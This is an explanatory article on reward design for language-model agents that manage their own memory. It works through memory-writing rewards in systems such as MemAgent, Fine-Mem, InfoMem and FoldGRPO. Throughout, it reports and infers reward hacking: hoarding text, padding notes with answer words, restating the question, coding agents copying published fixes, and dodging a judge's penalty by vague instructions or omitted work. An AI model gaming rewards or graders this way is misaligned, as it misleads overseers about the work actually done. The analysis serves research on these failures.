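# Reward design for language-model agents trained to manage their own memory

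## What a memory agent is and what its reward is meant to measure

A memory agent is a language model that keeps written notes because its input is longer than its context window, the amount of text the model can process at one time. Engineers measure this amount in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The input may be a book, a year of conversation, or the growing record of the agent's own searches and commands. The agent reads the input in pieces, decides what to write down after each one, and later has to work from its notes.

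Many systems leave those decisions to instructions in the prompt. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift towards reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and each update makes the behaviour in the better-scoring attempts more likely. The score usually depends on whether the agent gets the final result right, such as the answer to a question about the text. Developers want good notes, but a correct answer is much easier to check, and neither guarantees the other.

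Agents still keep notes even though some models now accept a million tokens. Part of the reason, according to Gou (2026) in *From Long Context to Selective Memory*, is that every token in the window takes computation and the cache of processed text grows with the input. Long inputs also make evidence harder to find among repetition and outdated statements, and models do not use all positions in a long text equally well. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MemAgent*, measured the drop in quality with questions that require facts from more than one article. A 14-billion-parameter model built for a million-token window answered 60% of them correctly when the articles came to about 7,000 tokens, 50% at 112,000 and none at 896,000. That model dates from early 2025 and newer ones probably score better, but longer inputs still require more computation and a larger cache.

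An agent's notes are useful only if they are selective. In *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) define memory formation as extracting what may be useful later rather than storing the whole history word for word. Gou warns that compressing too much breaks chains of evidence, while keeping too much adds delay and noise.

### One episode from start to finish

An episode is one complete attempt at one task. In each episode, a writer decides what to add, change or remove in memory, and a reader answers questions from that memory. A single model can fill both roles. The model's working context is all the text it can see at a given step.

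In *Mem-α* (Wang, Takanobu and colleagues, 2025), each episode starts with an empty memory and a long series of conversations that arrives in chunks. At each chunk, the writer receives the new text and the current memory, then issues commands to insert, update or delete entries. Questions come only after the last chunk. For each question, a fixed search program fetches the entries that best match the question's words, a separate model answers from those entries, and a scoring rule compares the result with the gold answer, the reference answer that counts as correct. On one of the paper's datasets, the main part of the reward is the fraction of questions answered correctly. The search program and the answering model do not change while the writer learns, which makes them frozen graders. Where correct answers can differ in wording, developers often have a language model, called a judge, do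 the scoring.

In other systems the model has the question in front of it from the start. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *InfoMem*, write that version down in two lines, with the same model in both roles:

memory after chunk *t* = model(memory after chunk *t* − 1, chunk *t*, question)

answer = model(question, final memory)

Yu and colleagues reprint a real episode of this kind. The question asks where in New York the director of the romantic comedy *Big Stone Gap* is based. The first chunk doesn't mention the film, but it mentions a Swedish songwriting team based in New York City, which the model records in case it is relevant. The second chunk adds nothing. The third contains an entry naming Adriana Trigiani as the film's director and another placing her in Greenwich Village. The model records both, leaves its memory unchanged for the remaining chunks, and answers correctly. The note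 about the songwriters stayed in memory to the end but didn't affect the reward.

What the writer has to learn depends on when it receives the question. If it has the question while writing, it can discard anything unrelated. Otherwise it has to predict what someone will ask, so keeping more is safer.

### Three forms of memory

The simplest form is a note of fixed length that the model overwrites. In MemAgent, which the *Big Stone Gap* episode comes from, the model reads 5,000 tokens at a time and after each chunk writes a new note of at most 1,024 tokens that replaces the old one. The work per chunk therefore stays constant however long the document is, but anything the model doesn't carry over is lost. Yu and colleagues give an example in which the model had to find where the former employer of the singer Sachin Warrier has its headquarters. By the time the relevant company, Tata Consultancy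 Services, appeared at turn 289, the model had filled its note with the head offices of pizza chains and a car-parts supplier. It added Tata at the bottom, where the length limit cut the entry off before the city. Later the model matched Tata with a city from one of the irrelevant entries and answered incorrectly.

A memory bank is a store outside the working context, made up of separate entries that the system retrieves by search. *Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the writer four operations: add, update, delete, and do nothing. In its example, a user mentions adopting a dog named Buddy and, in a later session, another named Scout. An untrained writer took the second remark for a contradiction, deleted Buddy and added Scout. The trained writer made a single update recording both dogs. There is no agreed way to keep such a bank. The tool instructions in *Uni-Mem* (2026) reserve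 updates for correcting or replacing existing facts and put new facts in new entries, so Scout would presumably get his own entry. Unlike a 1,024-token note, a bank can grow with the input, so the writer can keep nearly everything.

Context folding shortens the agent's own history. An agent that searches the web or repairs software produces a long trail of commands and results, which can fill the context window even without an outside document. In *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025), the agent opens a branch for a subtask, does the work there, and returns with a short message. The steps inside the branch then drop out of the working context, and only the message remains. The agent writes to memory by deciding where a branch begins and ends and what the message contains, and it reads that message as it continues the task.

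### Group-relative training

All these systems need a way to use scores to update the model. An outcome reward is a single score for the final answer or finished task. A step reward is a score for one intermediate action, such as a memory write. Suppose for now that the only reward is an outcome reward, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A reward of 1 carries little information by itself, because the task may have been easy.

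Group-relative training deals with this by comparison. The model attempts the same task several times (Yu and colleagues use 16 attempts, Han and colleagues eight), and chance in its word choices makes the attempts differ. The program scores each attempt and computes

advantage = reward − group mean

The update makes the text the model produced in that attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The method is called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), and DAPO is a refinement of it. GRPO is attractive in practice because, as Yan and colleagues point out, it compares each attempt with the others and so needs no additional estimate of how promising each situation is.

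Many versions also divide the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of their spread. Wang, Yan, Sun and their respective colleagues do this, but Yu and colleagues do not. The division changes how strongly training encourages or discourages each attempt, but not which of the two it does.

Yu and colleagues apply the whole attempt's advantage equally to everything the model wrote during it, so a successful attempt reinforces all of its memory writes, whether or not they were useful. If the *Big Stone Gap* episode scored above its group's average, the update reinforced the note about the songwriters as well as the note about the director. Over many tasks, these accidental reinforcements should partly cancel out, unless the unhelpful habit is itself correlated with success.

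### The goal and the proxy

The goal is a small memory from which the right answer follows. The outcome reward is a proxy that scores only whether the answer is right, not how small the memory is or whether the answer came from it. In the clearest example, which Han and colleagues describe, two attempts receive the same reward because they end in the same correct answer, even though one memory holds only the critical evidence and the other also holds a mass of redundant or distracting text.

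*DeltaMem* (2026) adds the objection that questions at the end of an episode cannot always cover every memory entry, so the writer loses no reward when an untested entry is wrong or missing. Asking more questions per episode would narrow that gap but not the one Han and colleagues describe. It might even widen theirs, because broader questioning gives the writer more incentive to keep everything.

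Reward hacking is earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on a family of language models, describes how training updates can reinforce this behaviour, so that scores rise while performance on the task does not improve. The model need not intend to cheat, because an update strengthens whatever behaviour preceded a high score and gives a shortcut found by chance the same credit as doing the task.

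Three shortcuts let a memory agent answer correctly without managing its memory well. The first is hoarding, which means keeping nearly all the input in memory so that the answer is included without any selection. The second is prior knowledge: the model may have learned the answer from its training data, in which case it can respond correctly whatever its notes contain. The closed-book score, the share of questions the model answers correctly with no document and no memory, measures this. The third is answer leakage, in which the correct answer reaches the agent by a path other than the material it was meant to remember.

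The clearest examples of leakage in training runs come from coding agents, whose tasks do not test memory. *MiMo-V2.6* reports agents that installed a newer release of the software they were supposed to repair and copied the fix from it. In *Maco-RL* (2026), a model working on the web framework Django retrieved the published fix from the project's version history, applied it, and checked the result. Both teams responded by cleaning up the task environments. In memory tasks, answers can leak from different places, so these cases make leakage plausible there but do not show how common it is.

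### Four attempts at one task

A made-up example shows how group-relative training handles hoarding. Suppose the model attempts one task four times, with a memory large enough to hold the entire text. In two attempts, the writer takes selective notes. One set contains what the question turns out to need, and the other lacks a needed detail. In the other two attempts, the writer copies everything, and the reader finds the answer both times.

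| Attempt | What the writer kept | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Selective notes | 1 | +0.25 |
| B | Selective notes | 0 | −0.75 |
| C | The whole text | 1 | +0.25 |
| D | The whole text | 1 | +0.25 |

The group mean is 0.75. Copying has an average advantage of +0.25, while selecting has an average of (0.25 − 0.75)/2, or −0.25. The update therefore makes copying more likely and selecting less likely, even though attempt A is the only one that did what the developers wanted. Dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.43 here, would change the averages to +0.58 and −0.58 but not the direction of the update.

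The two averages differ by 0.5, which is also the difference between the success rates, 100% for copying and 50% for selecting. The differences match because the group mean is subtracted from every reward and so cancels out of the comparison. The comparison therefore depends only on accuracy, not on the length of the memory. A model makes mistakes while learning to select, so early in training selecting is likely to score worse than copying. It can score better only where copying hurts accuracy, for instance because the reader misses the evidence among irrelevant text or because the text does not fit. A tight limit on the note, as in MemAgent, prevents wholesale copying, but the Warrier episode shows that a model can still fill the space with junk.

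If the selective notes improve and all four attempts score 1, the mean is 1 and every advantage is 1 − 1 = 0. The task then provides no training signal, so a model that copies half the time continues to do so. The same is true if all four attempts copied. Dividing by the standard deviation does not help, because it is also zero. Wang and colleagues add a small constant to the divisor, which makes the result zero instead of undefined. Some recipes still apply a mild penalty for drifting from a frozen reference copy of the model. Yu and colleagues give it a weight of 0.001. This penalty depends on how far the model's word choices have moved, not on the quality of its notes.

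Trainers can filter out tasks that are likely to end in such ties. Sun and colleagues ran a baseline agent eight times on each candidate coding task and dropped the tasks it solved every time. Filtering doesn't change the reward, so in any group where every attempt succeeds, a compact memory and a bloated one still score the same. To separate them, the reward must depend on something besides the answer. Wang and colleagues, for example, include a small bonus for compact memories.

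## Rewarding the final answer and rewarding single memory writes

MemAgent, which reads 5,000 tokens at a time and overwrites a single note, is trained on the final answer alone. A program gives that answer a reward of 1 if it is equivalent to the gold answer and 0 otherwise. Because the model starts each update afresh from its latest note, an attempt consists of several separate exchanges, each with its own prompt. Yu and colleagues adapted the reinforcement learning algorithm DAPO to apply the final answer's advantage to every exchange in the attempt. Most of their training texts contain 200 encyclopedia articles, or about 28,000 tokens, so the model writes six notes and one answer, and training encourages or discourages all seven together based on the answer's reward.

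That is very little information, but the model does learn from it. In *LOOK BACK TO REASON FORWARD*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested MemAgent with a three-billion-parameter model on questions about 200 articles. Accuracy rose from 35.9% before reinforcement learning to 60.9% after it.

As the *Big Stone Gap* episode illustrated, the reward does not distinguish a lean note from a cluttered one or a useful write from a useless one. Failed attempts have the same problem. Yu and colleagues reprint one in which the question was about the younger brother of a guest star in "The Hard Easy", an episode of the cartoon *Adventure Time*. At turn 143 the model read that the actor Brian Doyle-Murray is the older brother of Bill Murray. It wrote in its note that this had no direct bearing on the question, and some turns later that remark was gone. The model did not read that Doyle-Murray was a guest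 star until turn 215, and by then it could not answer. If this had happened in training while other attempts succeeded, the update would have discouraged every note in the episode, including the sensible ones, without indicating that the fact from turn 143 should have been kept.

The model can also answer incorrectly after writing a useful note. Another question asks for the population of the "country" that contains Brown State Fishing Lake. The gold answer is 9,984, the population of Brown County, Kansas, so "country" is probably a misprint for "county". The model's note included 9,984, but the model had interpreted the question early on as referring to the United States, and it answered incorrectly. The outcome reward for that note is 0, the same as for an empty one.

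Step rewards are meant to give the writer more precise feedback, but they require a measure of a good write other than the final score. The writer can learn to raise that measure without taking better notes.

### Questions about every chunk

Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Mem*, test the memory after each write. Their writer, a four-billion-parameter model, manages a memory bank by inserting, updating and deleting entries or skipping a chunk. A frozen 32-billion-parameter reader answers from the entries that a keyword search returns. Before training starts, GPT-4o-mini writes short factual questions about each chunk. A second model tries to answer them with only that chunk in front of it, and the questions it gets wrong drop out. Five questions remain per chunk, about 30,000 in all. During training, the reader answers them as soon as the writer has processed the chunk:

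chunk reward at step *t* = number of chunk *t*'s questions answered correctly from the memory after step *t* / 5

The writer therefore gets feedback on a chunk even if no final question touches it. The chunk reward is one of four terms:

reward at step *t* = share of the final score + format score + 0.5 × chunk reward + 0.05 × compression bonus

The format score checks that the writer's commands are valid, and the compression bonus is a small reward for a short memory. Each step receives a share of the final score, and the shares add up to that score over the whole attempt. The training texts average nearly 11 chunks, so a single step's share averages at most about 0.09. One more correct answer among the five chunk questions adds 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. By this arithmetic, the chunk questions can easily outweigh the final score at any one step. However, group-relative training compares attempts,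 so each term's influence depends on how much it varies between them.

The writer can take a shortcut under this reward by transcribing the chunk. It never sees the five questions, which GPT-4o-mini chose without regard to what the final questions ask. Any fact in the chunk may come up, so storing all of them is safest.

Ma and colleagues doubled the weight of the chunk reward from 0.5 to 1.0 and tested the resulting agent on Memalpha, a benchmark that resembles the training data, and on MemoryAgentBench, which has much longer texts. On Memalpha, the average memory grew from 10,200 to 17,400 tokens, making it longer than the source texts, which average about 10,800 tokens. On MemoryAgentBench, it grew only from 148,000 to 150,000 tokens. The average score over both benchmarks fell from 0.546 to 0.497.

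Ma and colleagues attribute the growth on Memalpha to excessive memorization at each step, which seems right. But the measurement covers only length, so it is still an inference that the writer was copying passages rather than restating the same facts several times or adding context to them.

### Credit for the entries behind an answer

Fine-Mem also divides the final score among the steps according to which memory entries the search program fetched for the reader. Each final question carries an equal part of the score. If the reader answers correctly, the question's part goes to the steps that wrote the retrieved entries, in proportion to how many each step wrote:

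credit of step *t* = sum over final questions of (score on the question / number of questions) × (retrieved entries from step *t* / all retrieved entries)

Suppose there are two final questions and ten steps. For the first question, the search returns three entries from step 2 and one from step 5, and the reader answers correctly. The reader gets the second question wrong, so the final score is 0.5. Step 2 receives 0.5 × 3/4 = 0.375 credit, step 5 receives 0.125, and the other eight steps receive nothing.

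To keep the feedback from depending too heavily on a few questions, Ma and colleagues mix this credit half and half with an equal division of the score:

share of step *t* = 0.5 × (final score / number of steps) + 0.5 × credit of step *t*

Step 2 gets about 0.21, step 5 gets about 0.09, and each of the others gets 0.025. The shares still add up to 0.5, as in every attempt.

Ma and colleagues call the retrieved entries evidence, but the formula counts an entry whether or not the reader relied on it. Based on the formula alone, this reward would probably encourage padding. A writer could earn credit by filling entries with words that questions are likely to contain, or by storing one fact in several entries so that they take up more of the retrieved places. Skipping an irrelevant chunk or deleting an outdated entry earns only the equal share, because neither leaves anything for the search to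 find.

The measurements support the opposite conclusion. Ma and colleagues trained one version with only the outcome reward, two with one addition each, and one with both additions.

| Version | Score, Memalpha | Score, MemoryAgentBench | Memory in tokens, Memalpha | Memory in tokens, MemoryAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 0.648 | 0.605 | 10,700 | 174,000 |
| With chunk questions | 0.657 | 0.621 | 13,400 | 159,000 |
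| With credit for retrieved entries | 0.641 | 0.603 | 9,300 | 112,000 |
| With both | 0.663 | 0.664 | 10,200 | 148,000 |

Giving credit for retrieved entries shortened the memory by 13% on one benchmark and 36% on the other, with almost no loss of accuracy. Perhaps the writer learned to leave out entries that the search never returned. The memories didn't grow longer, even though the formula seems to reward padding. The remaining entries may still have been stuffed with likely keywords, since memory length doesn't measure that.

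The chunk questions lengthened the memory on Memalpha, again beyond the length of the source texts, and shortened it on MemoryAgentBench. On MemoryAgentBench, the longer benchmark, the two additions changed the score by +0.016 and −0.002 separately but raised it by 0.059 together. Ma and colleagues conclude that the two complement each other. They may, since the chunk questions reward what the writer takes in and the credit rewards what can be retrieved later. But seven of the nine test sets in MemoryAgentBench each consist of a single long text, so a few lucky or unlucky memories could account for a good part of the difference.

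The share of Fine-Mem's lead over the earlier system Mem-α that comes from the step rewards differs by benchmark. On Memalpha, Mem-α scored 0.619 in the same tests and the full Fine-Mem scored 0.663. The outcome-only version achieved about two thirds of that gain, with a simpler memory structure than Mem-α's. On MemoryAgentBench, where Mem-α scored 0.592, most of the improvement came with the step rewards.

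### Counting the answer's words

Shi and colleagues' step rewards need no additional questions. Like MemAgent, their system, ReMemR1, overwrites a single note, but it also stores every earlier version. After each update, the model writes a search query, and a program finds the old note that shares the most words with the query. The model then reads this old note together with the next chunk. In the *Adventure Time* episode, a search for Doyle-Murray at turn 215 could in principle have brought back the remark from turn 143. A fact the model never wrote down would still be lost.

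To reward a single update, Shi and colleagues look for the words of the gold answer:

memory reward at step *t* = share of the gold answer's words in the new note − share in the previous note

A similar term rewards a search if the old note supplies answer words that are missing from both the current note and the current chunk. A third term rewards correct formatting. Training compares the sum of these terms with the average of the other attempts at the same step, and combines the result with the ordinary comparison of final answers:

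advantage at step *t* = α × outcome advantage + (1 − α) × step advantage

Shi and colleagues normally set α to 0.8, so that the final answer has four times the weight of the step rewards.

In the *Big Stone Gap* question, the gold answer is "Greenwich Village, New York City", which has five words. The useless note about the songwriters "based in New York City" contains three of them, so it would earn 0.6 under the word-count formula. The later update, which names the right neighbourhood, would earn the remaining 0.4. Recording that Adriana Trigiani directed the film would earn nothing, even though the answer can't be reached without that fact.

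Each step's memory reward is the change in the share of the answer's words that appear in the note. Over a whole attempt, the intermediate values cancel, so the rewards add up to the share in the final note. Evidence that uses other words never counts, even if it is necessary. If a question asks for a city, the writer can raise its expected reward by listing every city it comes across. This is an inference from the formula, and Shi and colleagues do not report such lists.

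The memory term in Shi and colleagues' printed formula probably contains a slip in notation. By their definition of the word count, the term would measure the share of the *note's* words that belong to the answer, so a note containing only the answer would score highest. Their explanation in words and their formula for the search term both fit the reading given above.

The comparison between attempts has its own weakness, which is that the attempts do not start each step from the same note. Shi and colleagues argue that the comparison isolates the effect of a single write because every attempt reads the same chunk at the same step. Suppose the text gives the answer twice, and one attempt records it at step 3 and another at step 5. If the group contains only these two attempts, the memory part of the advantage is as follows.

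| Attempt | Reward at step 3 | Advantage at step 3 | Reward at step 5 | Advantage at step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records the answer at step 3 | 1 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Records the answer at step 5 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 | +0.5 |

At step 5 of the first attempt, the model leaves a correct note alone, and training discourages that choice. The low weight of the step rewards limits the harm. Restarting several attempts from the same note before step 5 would give a cleaner comparison, because only the new write would differ, but the model would have to generate many more continuations.

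The best evidence on the word-count reward comes from varying α. The table gives accuracy on questions with different numbers of articles.

| α | 200 articles | 400 articles | 1,600 articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (outcome reward only) | 61.5% | 59.6% | 64.1% |
| 0.8 | 63.8% | 74.0% | 65.0% |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| 0.2 | 55.9% | 62.5% | 45.7% |

A small amount of step reward helps, but a large amount hurts. The size of the benefit is less clear, because the gain is about 14 points with 400 articles but only one or two with 200 and 1,600. The model trained only on the outcome reward also did worse with 400 articles than with 1,600, which is hard to explain except as chance.

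When the step scores and the final answer were weighted equally, training collapsed midway. Shi and colleagues attribute the collapse to noisy step scores that had come to dominate the final answer. This is a measured failure of the reward, but not an observed case of a model padding its notes with answer words.

Han and colleagues suspect that something like padding does happen. In their test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, ReMemR1 scored 28.9% on a set of synthetic questions, below the 34.7% of a model trained on outcome reward alone. They suggest that a reward based on counting words may encourage memories that overlap with the answer instead of memories that contain evidence for it. Their comparison can't establish this, because ReMemR1 differs in its search mechanism as well as its reward. Shi and colleagues also found that an untrained three-billion-parameter model got ReMemR1's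 more complicated output format wrong in about 40% of steps, and the model in Han and colleagues' test, at half that size, may have had more trouble with it.

### Measuring how likely the memory makes the answer

InfoMem replaces the word count with the model's own probabilities. Han and colleagues feed the gold answer to the model token by token and read off how probable the model finds each token, once with the final note in the prompt and once with an empty note:

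gain = (log probability of the gold answer with the note − log probability without it) / number of tokens in the answer

If the model gives each token of the answer a probability of 0.1 without the note and 0.8 with it, the gain is log 8, or about 2.1. A note can score well without repeating the answer's words if the model can work out the answer from it. Recording the director of *Big Stone Gap* would therefore raise the score, at least if the note also contains the rest of the evidence.

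Han and colleagues add the gain only to attempts that end in the correct answer. Within each group, they subtract the average gain of the successful attempts and divide by its standard deviation, then multiply by 0.2:

reward = 1 + 0.2 × normalized gain, if the answer is correct

reward = 0, if it is wrong

This breaks the ties that an outcome reward leaves. If two attempts out of eight succeed and their gains differ, one now receives 1.2 and the other 0.8, where both used to receive 1. Even a group in which every attempt succeeds can provide a training signal. But dividing by the standard deviation makes the bonus insensitive to the size of the difference. With two successful attempts, a tiny difference between the gains produces practically the same 1.2 and 0.8 as a large one. The bonus also favors the note that makes the model more confident in the answer, which need not be the shorter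 note, so clutter lowers the reward only if it lowers that confidence.

Han and colleagues tested whether the gain can be used to identify genuine evidence. They took questions with a supporting passage and had Gemini 3 Flash write two altered versions of each passage, similar in topic and style but with the decisive facts changed. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly with the passage and incorrectly without it, so that correct answers depended on the passage. Then they ranked the three passages by gain and averaged the reciprocal of the genuine passage's rank, which is 1 for a perfect method and 0.61 for random ranking. The gain scored 0.977, compared with 0.727 for the best measure of similarity in meaning and 0.792 for the best measure based on the model's attention.

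This is a good result, but the test omits the case that matters most for a memory writer, a passage that states the answer without supporting it, because Gemini had instructions not to reveal the gold answer in the altered passages. Answers in the dataset, SQuAD, are phrases copied from the passage, so a simple search for the answer's words would probably also have found the genuine passage most of the time.

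Training with the gain produced modest improvements over outcome reward alone. Han and colleagues trained a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 512 examples. On a benchmark of questions about collections of documents, it answered 64 of 329 correctly, compared with 54 for outcome reward alone. On LongMemEval, which tests memory of long conversations, it answered 64 of 500 correctly, compared with 50. Han and colleagues ran each evaluation only once, so these results are encouraging but not conclusive. Without the normalization, the score on the document benchmark fell to 53, about the same as with outcome reward alone.

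In the paper's most informative experiment, Han and colleagues rewarded a note for raising the probability of the *question* instead of the gold answer. A useful note should be about what the question asks, but the easiest way to make a question predictable is to write it down. The agent learned to hack the reward this way. The share of final notes that repeated the question rose quickly during training, while under the normal reward it stayed close to zero. Accuracy on the synthetic questions was 26.2%, worse than with no additional reward.

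By the same reasoning, the easiest way to make an answer predictable is to write it down. The sentence "The answer is Greenwich Village, New York City" should raise the probability of the gold answer at least as much as the two facts from which it follows. The writer's prompt contains the question but not the gold answer, so the writer has to guess. A wrong guess in the note earns nothing extra, because only successful attempts receive a bonus. A correct guess can earn more than careful evidence, whether the model based the guess on the text, already knew the answer or was lucky.

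A correct guess scores as well as evidence, but it makes a worse memory because the model has no grounds for revising it when a later chunk contradicts it, and a person who reads the note can't check it. The outcome reward already does not penalize such guesses, since the model can copy them into its final answer, and InfoMem's gain actively rewards them.

Nobody has measured this for InfoMem. Han and colleagues mention a related risk, that training may favour notes that are closely associated with the expected answer but leave out important qualifications. They do not test for it. Their question variant makes the risk more credible, because training there readily produced text that made the target easy to predict. A simple, direct test would be to delete every statement of the answer from the final notes and check whether a reader can still derive it from what remains.

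The bonus had to be restricted to successful attempts. The fishing-lake episode suggests a reason to reward failed attempts too, since the note contained the useful figure and the model misunderstood the question. But when Han and colleagues gave the gain to failed attempts only, or to all attempts, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. It stayed near zero afterwards when all attempts received the gain. They conjecture that notes from failed attempts became too noisy to learn from.

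### When the writer does not know what will be asked

A writer that has not seen the question cannot prepare its answer, so a probability-based reward encourages different behavior, as an experiment at the job platform LinkedIn illustrates. In *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to condense a member's profile, professional records, searches and earlier job activity into a short summary. A much larger frozen model reads the summary alongside a job posting that the writer has not seen and predicts whether the member will apply. The summary serves as a memory, although the writer is not a full memory agent because it writes once and never updates the text.

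Arora and colleagues describe two ways to score such a prediction. The simpler one gives 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The other uses the larger model's confidence:

reward = log *p*(yes) − log *p*(no), if the member applied

reward = log *p*(no) − log *p*(yes), if the member did not

With the simple score, a correct prediction earns 1 whether the larger model was 60% or 99% sure. With the confidence score, it earns about 0.4 at 60% and 4.6 at 99%. The confidence score gives the writer more to learn from, but it also lets the writer nearly always raise its reward by making the reader a little surer. Arora and colleagues limit the reward to between −4 and 6 so that extreme values do not dominate training.

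In their training runs, the writer learned to raise its reward by writing more. Without a limit, the summaries grew so fast that Arora and colleagues stopped the run early. They call this reward hacking and explain that a longer text is more likely to contain something that changes the prediction. This failure was observed, unlike the guessed answers in InfoMem, although the growth in length is better documented than its cause. The larger model predicted about as well as OpenAI's o1 and stayed frozen throughout, so using a competent, fixed grader was not enough to prevent the problem. An instruction in the prompt to keep the summary short slowed the growth but didn't stop it. The length settled at around 150 tokens only when they subtracted a penalty for excess length from the reward.

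## Rewarding agents that fold their own working context

In context folding, an agent has to remember its own work. Sun and colleagues have their agent plan in a main thread and open a branch, with written instructions, for each subtask. Inside a branch, the agent can still see the main thread but cannot open another branch. Every search, command and result adds to the context. When the agent returns to the main thread, the system cuts the context back to the point where the branch began and appends only the agent's message about the outcome. The agent then plans its next subtask from this shortened history.

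In one example, the agent had to identify a research publication from a list of clues. It explored the topic and found a candidate, but couldn't confirm that it matched all the clues. It then widened the search and found the right publication. The episode came to 107,000 tokens, but using four branches reduced the working context to 6,000.

Folding keeps the working context small without reducing the total work. Sun and colleagues allow 32,768 tokens in the working context and up to ten branches, or about 328,000 tokens in total. During training, the agent's output on hard research questions grew from about 100,000 to over 160,000 tokens.

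### FoldGRPO

The outcome reward is 1 for a correct answer, or for a software repair that passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. With this reward alone, Sun and colleagues saw agents do bulky work in the main thread until they ran out of room. Agents also finished a subtask and then carried on with the next one in the same branch instead of returning. Their training method, FoldGRPO, adds penalties for individual tokens:

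| Trigger | Tokens penalized | Penalty *Q* |
|---|---|---|
| The main thread fills more than half of the context limit | All of the main thread, except turns that open a branch | −1 |
| A judge finds that a branch went beyond its subtask | The whole branch | −0.2 |
| A tool call fails | The turn with the failed call | −1 |

All other tokens have a *Q* of 0. If *R* is the attempt's outcome reward, then for each token the model wrote,

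advantage = (clip(*R* + *Q*, 0, 1) − group mean of *R*) / standard deviation of *R*

where clip forces the sum into the range from 0 to 1. Training maximizes the average, over all the tokens the group's attempts contain, of

min(ratio × advantage, clip(ratio, 0.8, 1.28) × advantage)

The ratio is the token's probability under the model in training, divided by its probability under the version that generated it. Clipping the ratio removes the incentive to move far from that version in one update. Both probabilities are conditional on the folded history, so training uses the same text that was in the agent's context at that step. Tokens from tools, such as search results, are excluded.

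Suppose four of eight attempts succeed, so the group mean is 0.5. Before division by the standard deviation, an ordinary token in a successful attempt has an advantage of +0.5. A token in a branch that went beyond its subtask has an advantage of 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3, so training still encourages the branch, but less strongly. With eight attempts, this small penalty makes the advantage negative only if at least seven succeed. The penalty for an overfull main thread is much harsher and lowers the advantage to −0.5, the same as in a failed attempt. Read literally, the rule applies even to the turn that gives the correct final answer.

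The penalties have no effect in failed attempts, because the clipped sum cannot fall below 0. If an agent fails because it never folded, every token receives the same negative advantage, so the update does not identify the lack of folding as the cause. The agent has to learn this from successful attempts.

GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, decides whether the out-of-scope penalty applies by comparing the branch's instructions with the message it returns. An agent could avoid the penalty by writing very broad instructions or by leaving the extra work out of its message. Sun and colleagues don't report either behavior, but the formula doesn't discourage them. None of the penalties depends on whether the message is accurate and complete, so the agent learns what to put in it from the outcome reward alone.

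Sun and colleagues trained the same 36-billion-parameter model with and without the penalties and tested it on 150 research questions and 500 coding tasks.

| Measure | Before training | Outcome reward only | FoldGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research: correct answers | 42.0% | 56.7% | 62.0% |
| Research: finished within the limit | 80.6% | 73.8% | 93.5% |
| Research: main thread, in tokens | 12,195 | 22,285 | 7,752 |
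| Research: branches that kept to their subtask | 77.4% | 76.2% | 89.5% |
| Coding: tasks solved | 49.2% | 56.4% | 58.0% |
| Coding: finished within the limit | 78.1% | 61.2% | 96.2% |
| Coding: main thread, in tokens | 47,475 | 48,908 | 8,885 |
| Coding: branches that kept to their subtask | 47.3% | 41.9% | 75.4% |

With the outcome reward alone, the agent left more of its work unfolded. On the research questions, the main thread nearly doubled in length and fewer attempts finished within the limit, yet accuracy rose by almost 15 points. The agent opened slightly more branches per question, up from 3.5 to 3.9, but it also did more work outside them.

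The penalties reversed this, and the effect on behaviour is far too large to be chance. The effect on accuracy is less certain, because the agent trained with FoldGRPO solved only eight more research questions and eight more coding tasks than the one trained with the outcome reward, and another training run could easily shift the results by that much. Two of the coding figures for the main thread also exceed the 32,768-token limit, which is odd, so comparing the figures is safer than relying on their absolute values. Sun and colleagues compare all three penalties with none, so it isn't clear how much each contributes.

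### When a summary changes what the agent sees

Shao, Miao and colleagues (2025) argue in *FoldAct* that penalties for bad folding habits do not go far enough, because summaries need different training from other actions. After their search agent writes a summary, it has only the question, the summary and whatever it finds next. If a training update makes its summaries slightly worse, later steps start from poorer information, more attempts fail, and the next update has worse data to learn from. They warn that this cycle can cause training to collapse.

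They also claim that it violates a core assumption of reinforcement learning, namely that the agent's observations do not depend on its own policy. This seems overstated. A search agent's queries also determine which pages it sees, and reinforcement learning routinely handles this. Summaries differ mainly in degree. They are riskier because one short text replaces the whole history, so a single omission affects every later step.

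Their other concern is how little of the training signal reaches the summaries. The usual objective adds up one term for every token, so if summaries make up 10% of the tokens, they contribute about 10% of the update, however important they are. The 10% is Shao and colleagues' illustration and not a measurement. FoldAct computes one loss for summary tokens and another for all other tokens, each with its own advantage, and adds the two. The summary's advantage comes from a separate reward:

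summary reward = −0.2 if the agent wrote the summary before it had any information to summarize

summary reward = +0.2 if the attempt succeeded and the agent used the summary

The penalty is meant to prevent invented summaries, but under this rule it applies only to summaries written without any source material. A false statement in a summary of real search results does not lower the reward unless it leads to a wrong answer. Shao and colleagues call the bonus a reward for retaining information, but it is an outcome reward given specifically to summaries. A rambling summary receives the same bonus as a precise one if both attempts succeed.

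FoldAct's third addition is a consistency loss, which compares the folded context with the full history:

consistency loss = sum over turns of KL(probabilities given the folded context ‖ probabilities given the full history)

The KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero if they are identical. The system stores the full history and runs the text the agent wrote through the model again with that history in the prompt. Suppose a summary leaves out that the agent has already ruled out a candidate. The model might well search for that candidate again if it has only the summary, but would be unlikely to if it has the full history, so the loss goes up.

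This loss tests a summary more directly than the ±0.2 rewards do, because it depends on whether the missing text would have changed the agent's next step. But it doesn't score the summary's content. It can also fall because the model becomes less sensitive to details in the full history, which would make the two contexts look equivalent without improving the summary.

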